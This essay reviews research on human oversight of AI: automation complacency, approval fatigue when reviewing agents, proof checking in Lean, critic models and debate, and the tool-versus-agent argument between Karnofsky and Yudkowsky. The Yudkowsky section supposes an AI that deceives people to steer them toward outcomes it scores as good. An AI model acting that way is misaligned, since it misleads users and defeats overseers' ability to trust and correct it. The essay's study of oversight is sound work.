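Bainbridge supported her argument with earlier research but did not test it in an experiment. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) gives two examples from aviation. On a Boeing 747 over the Pacific, an engine gradually failed while the autopilot compensated with the rudder, so the pilot didn't notice. When the autopilot could no longer compensate, the plane fell thousands of feet before the crew recovered it. In Detroit in 1987, the crew of an MD-80 tried to take off with the wings wrongly set. They had relied on a warning system that did not sound, and only one person on board survived.

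Both crews were trained pilots, so they presumably had good mental models of flying, but they lacked situation awareness, an understanding of what is happening at the moment. Similarly, an adviser who knows all about exit fees will still approve a bad loan if she doesn't know that the client may move. A mental model of the domain is therefore not enough for oversight, even where it is necessary.

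In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people chose routes with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to give advice. When the system failed and they had to decide alone, people who had relied on it took longer than those who had worked without it. They still knew the basic facts but had a poorer understanding of what those facts meant for the task. This loss was greatest under full automation. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had gone from working with the information to passively receiving it.

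That result supports the case against directive answers, but a later experiment complicates it. Kaber and Endsley had 30 students destroy coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached the centre. A computer took over different parts of the work and sometimes failed for a minute. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports that students recovered worse from failures if the computer had been carrying out the actions. But they had better situation awareness when the computer chose between options. Perhaps making fewer choices left them more attention for the screen.

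These were short sessions with a simple game, so they are weak evidence of what a mortgage adviser would know after a year. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* notes that few researchers had systematically studied how the degree of automation affects people, and that the results were mixed. Still, *Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, warns that reducing people's active involvement may harm their understanding, slow their response to emergencies and eventually erode their skills.

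Endsley later called the pattern the "automation conundrum". According to *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), the more reliable a system becomes, the less its operators know about what is going on and the less likely they are to be able to take over.

Results can improve even when oversight gets worse. Suppose an assistant gives bad advice 2% of the time and an adviser catches half of it, so 1% of clients get bad advice. If a better assistant is wrong only 0.5% of the time, but the adviser has become so inattentive that she catches only one mistake in ten, 0.45% of clients get bad advice. Clients are then better off on average, unless the remaining mistakes are much more harmful.

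### Knowing the system or knowing the subject

An overseer can have a mental model of the AI system, of the subject it is working on, or of both. For example, an adviser may know that the assistant reads only the first page of an application without knowing what an exit fee is. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowing more about the system makes people better overseers.

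Researchers gave 48 people up to 20 minutes to write a cover letter with an AI that suggested how to continue each sentence. The participants all used English daily but had little experience with such tools. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant, and the rest watched a nine-minute version that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers had the system put a spelling or grammar mistake into two of every five suggestions.

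In a study by Rismani and colleagues, the group that knew more about how the system worked accepted more of the faulty suggestions, and their finished letters contained more errors for their length, by 0.67 SD. The researchers had expected this group to catch more of the mistakes. Judges found no difference between the groups in how relevant, clear or well-pitched the letters were.

Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding how the assistant worked made people trust it too much. But the longer video may simply have tired its viewers. They were also worse at answering a basic question about whether the assistant used AI, and the researchers think the video's length may have contributed. The groups also differed in language, with native English speakers making up 67% of the short-video group and 42% of the long-video group. The researchers found no sign that this explained which suggestions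 people accepted, but with a sample of 48 they could easily have missed an effect. In their eight-person pilot study, those who had learned how the system worked accepted proportionally fewer faulty suggestions, the opposite of the main result.

The experiment concerns users' mental models of the AI system, not of the subject. All the participants knew enough English to recognise the mistakes, and all noticed that the suggestions contained some, but mistakes still ended up in the letters. So even people who know the subject need a reason to look closely, and an explanation of how the AI works may not give them one. The result might differ for errors that come from how the system works. Rismani and colleagues cite research finding that drivers who understood how adaptive cruise control adjusts a car's speed to the traffic were better at overriding it when it was unsafe.

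Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. They must also be able to interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

Most of these demands concern the system. Article 14 doesn't explicitly require an overseer to be able to do the task unaided, although someone who knows nothing about loans probably couldn't interpret a loan recommendation correctly. Article 26 comes closer to doing so, since it requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. An organisation could meet that requirement when it appoints an experienced adviser but fail to meet it five years later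 if her skills have faded.

### When the overseer supervises an agent

An AI agent carries out many steps of a task by itself, such as editing files or sending payments, and may ask a person to approve some of them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, August 2026) argues that the way companies now build and use agents undermines the oversight meant to make them safe.

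Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent produces plans, reasoning and actions faster than anyone can review them, and that people who have to approve one request after another stop reading closely, which they call approval fatigue. This can happen without any loss of skill. Even an excellent adviser who has to approve 300 steps an hour has only 12 seconds for each.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of AI erodes the skills and critical thinking that overseers need. The evidence is weaker than their claim. They cite the EEG study of essay writers, which measured brain activity during a task but did not test for a lasting loss of ability. The studies of doctors and news readers give good reason to test for such a loss, but none of them reliably shows one.

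Mitchell and colleagues' most original point is that training could create a feedback loop. Developers often use people's approvals to train their systems. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident, training will favour confident summaries and simplified plans, which are even harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues don't measure whether this loop occurs.

They propose that overseers should sometimes record their own view before seeing the agent's, regularly do the task without AI, and take breaks. Organisations could also plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether reviewers catch them. Bainbridge had warned against a similar idea because operators who see a system fail more often will stop trusting it. But planted errors would at least give organisations a direct measure of oversight, which most lack, and reviewers who know that some errors are planted can still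 trust the agent's real work.

Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. That is a real difference, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt to agents. Another objection is that overseers will have little to do once AI systems reliably share people's aims. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that safety rules require oversight now. They accept that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can make up for an overseer who is exhausted or doesn't know the subject.

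### Checking without understanding

The strongest reply is that checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Anyone can check a completed Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, even if they couldn't have solved it. If every task were like that, people could oversee AI without being able to do its work.

Computer-checked mathematics is an extreme example. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Suppose an AI wrote a Lean proof 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second without sleeping would take 197 days, but a computer could check it without anyone reading all of it.

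Lean makes this possible because a small program, the kernel, accepts a line only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same rules whether a person or an AI wrote the line, and whether or not anyone understands why it is there, so people have to trust the kernel but not the AI.

They still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant to prove. The Riemann hypothesis, which bears on how the prime numbers are distributed, shows how the two could differ. It concerns the zeta function, which is the sum 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + … when the real part of *s* is greater than 1. For other values of *s* the sum has no finite value, so mathematicians extend the function to them by a different method. The hypothesis is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the extended function equals zero only where the real part of *s* is 1/2.

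Suppose someone wrote the statement in Lean but forgot the extension, and covered only numbers whose real part is greater than 1. The function is never zero there, so the statement "wherever the function is zero, the real part is 1/2" would be true only because there are no such places. Lean would correctly certify a short proof of it, but nobody would have learned anything about the primes. A person has to know what the zeta function is to catch the mistake.

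People also have to check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions, which Lean can list, and that the kernel works, which is one reason to run independent checks. All this requires some mathematical understanding, but only of a short statement and the definitions it uses. A few specialists can provide that understanding for everyone else.

Anyone can check a proposed solution to a Rubik's Cube by turning the faces, but this doesn't reveal whether a shorter solution exists. Yudkowsky (2012) recounts in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* that mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to find a way to solve every position within 20. Even now, nobody can compute the shortest solution to every position. Checking advice often has the same limit. A borrower can easily check that she can afford the payments on a fixed loan, but finding out whether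 another loan would suit her better is much of the work she wanted the assistant to do.

### Critics, debates and tasks with no checker

When no program can check an answer, a second AI, called a critic model, might help by looking for faults in the answer and reporting them. The adviser then doesn't have to think of the exit fee herself. She still has to judge whether the critic's objection is a good one, but that is easier than coming up with it. Critics can also miss the same faults as the first model, since models from different companies sometimes give very similar answers.

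In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers while a person decides who won. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than exposing one, so that a judge could reach the truth about subjects beyond their own knowledge.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had people answer questions about stories they hadn't read, while AI debaters who had the text argued for opposing answers. After a debate, people chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% for people who had only the question. This is good evidence that people can judge some disputes without knowing the material. But the debaters could quote from the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were real, so the judges had reliable evidence. The judges also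 needed only ordinary knowledge of how stories work, whereas someone judging a debate about mortgages needs to know why a sale date might matter.

For many tasks, people can't write down in advance what a good answer is. Software developers often use tests, which run the code and compare the results with the expected ones. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent's code was correct if it passed its tests. But tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. A loan calculator could pass a hundred tests and still ignore exit fees if no test included an early sale.

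Town planning and public policy are even further from having a checker. Matuschak thinks that supervisors of such work will still need the field's vocabulary and a sense of what is good ("taste"), but doesn't know how much taste people can acquire without making things themselves.

The need for a mental model therefore depends on how much of the task people can specify. If a program can check the whole answer, a person needs to understand only the question. Otherwise, the person needs to understand whatever the program doesn't check. For the loan, that includes the client's plans, which no calculation can supply.

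### Google Maps as a model for safe AI

Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed Google Maps as a model for safe AI. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of very intelligent machines. One of his objections was that the charity had neglected the difference between tools and agents.

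Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one. A user who doesn't like it can change the settings and get another. Karnofsky called this kind of software a tool. Tools and agents both work out which action would score highest, but an agent then carries it out, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results and other actions that would also score well. Karnofsky thought that even extremely capable AI could work as a tool, and that this would be far safer because people would see its reasoning before anything happened.

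His tool shows alternatives and consequences and leaves the decision to a person, much as a domain map is meant to. Google Maps can do the same when a user looks at the whole map, but it gives directive answers when it reads out instructions such as "turn left in 200 metres". People who follow each instruction without thinking have in effect let the program choose the route, even though they are steering.

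Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked at the charity, replied that Karnofsky had treated the display as the easy part. A route is simple to draw on a map. But suppose Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, tells you to move a pawn or lose the game. An accurate explanation would be a search through billions of possible move sequences. Or suppose an AI proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that would cure cancer. People can't work out for themselves whether the protein would fold as predicted, so they would have to take the answer on faith.

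Designers could require the AI to choose plans that people can understand. Yudkowsky thought this would create new problems, because someone has to define what counts as a good explanation. If the AI scores explanations only by their outcomes, it might tell people something false that leads them to do what it counts as good. He expected designers of an AI tool to need much the same expertise as designers of a safe agent.

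He also doubted that people would keep choosing tools. Cars adjust the fuel mixture without the driver's approval, and trading programs place orders without someone approving each one, because asking every time is more trouble than it is worth. The spread of AI agents since then suggests he was right.

Readable displays can still be useful despite Yudkowsky's examples. People could test the protein in a laboratory without understanding why it folds, and a chess player can learn a lot from three well-chosen lines of play. But a reader who doesn't know the game can't tell whether those lines leave out the move that matters. Bainbridge had noticed a similar trade-off in factories. She wrote that if operators are to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a speed they can follow, even if that isn't technically the most efficient way.

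This is hardly a problem for the two loans, because the break-even table has five rows. It becomes a problem when the choice depends on thousands of interacting facts. A domain map must then leave most of them out, so its readers have to trust whoever decided what to include.

### Where the next overseers will come from

People who already understand a subject may be able to oversee AI's work in it for years. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of operators who had once controlled them by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have those skills. The same could happen wherever beginners learn by doing work that an AI now does. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, programmers who had used an AI assistant fell furthest behind on debugging, the skill they would most need to supervise its code.

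A shortage would develop slowly. A country might have 900 mortgage advisers, all able to compare loans without AI. If careers last 30 years, 30 advisers retire and 30 start each year. If AI leaves half of the new advisers unable to work without it, the number who can compare loans unaided would fall by 15 a year. After five years it would be 825, and few people would notice. After 30 years it would be 450, and no one who trained before the change would still be working.

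Each employer may also have little reason to prevent this. A firm that has beginners compare loans by hand pays for their slower work, but another firm can then hire them. If AI does a beginner's job more cheaply, a firm may stop hiring beginners and rely on experts other firms have trained.

But the supply of experts could adjust, because a shortage would raise their pay and lead more people to train. Trainees can also practise in simulators, as pilots do, or learn from an AI tutor, and a country may not need 900 experts if 450 can check everyone else's work. Bainbridge suggested that operators practise, either on the real plant for a short time in each shift or in a simulator. She thought the most successful automated systems might need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

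Andrew Peterson's *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (2024) models mathematically how a society could lose knowledge by relying on AI. People in the model can learn from cheaper AI content that clusters around common views, or pay more to learn from the full range. When AI content was 20% cheaper, people's beliefs ended up 2.3 times further from the truth than when there was no discount. This result depends on the assumption that AI gives people a narrower range of views.

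Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, instead model how two abilities, reasoning about new problems and knowledge from experience, affect each other over time. AI can strengthen or weaken those effects. If people use reasoning less to build knowledge, the model can reach a tipping point beyond which the stable state with healthy levels of both abilities no longer exists. A small further change could then cause a large decline. With other settings, AI improves both abilities.

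Jolakoski and colleagues say that irreversible decline is a hypothesis that current evidence doesn't establish. Both models show that a collapse is possible under certain assumptions, but estimating how likely it is would require measuring how strongly AI affects learning over years, which no study has done well.

A fall in the number of students taking computing would be weak evidence that a country will run short of people who can oversee AI. Students may choose other subjects for many reasons, and a smaller field may still produce plenty of experts. Enrolment figures also don't measure what students can do without AI. A small class that learns to debug unaided could supply more overseers than a larger one that doesn't. Researchers would learn more by giving each year's graduates the same kind of debugging test without AI.

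### Whether better answers make better overseers

If directive answers leave people with weaker mental models, and overseers need mental models, then answers that teach should produce better overseers. Both premises have some support, but the experiments on hints, reasons and other designs did not test the whole argument. The researchers usually removed the AI and tested whether people could do the task alone. They did not give people new AI answers some weeks later and count how many mistakes they caught.

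The experiment on choosing exercises by Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues came closest to testing this, because its AI sometimes gave bad advice. The explanations that taught people more did not make them less likely to follow that advice, although this was during training, when they had only begun to learn. The result suggests that knowing more about a subject doesn't automatically make people more critical of an AI, which fits the finding that people who could recognise bad grammar still let it into their cover letters.

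Bainbridge expected advice to affect oversight. She wrote that operators who follow a computer's advice get "no practice in being 'intelligent'" and react more slowly than those who can work out the steps themselves. She gave no data on whether some kinds of advice do less harm than others.

Researchers could test this with trainee mortgage advisers. For three months, some would receive one-word recommendations, some would receive recommendations with the break-even table, and some would get hints and choose a loan themselves before seeing the assistant's choice. All would then review 100 recommendations from a different assistant, ten of which contained planted errors. The researchers would record whether the trainees noticed each error and could explain it, how much they thought it would cost the client, and what they recommended instead. They would also count how many good recommendations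 the trainees rejected, because a trainee who rejects everything catches every error. Half of the trainees in each group could have a critic model. If the trainees given one-word recommendations did as well as the rest when they had the critic, overseers would need less knowledge of their own than Bainbridge thought.
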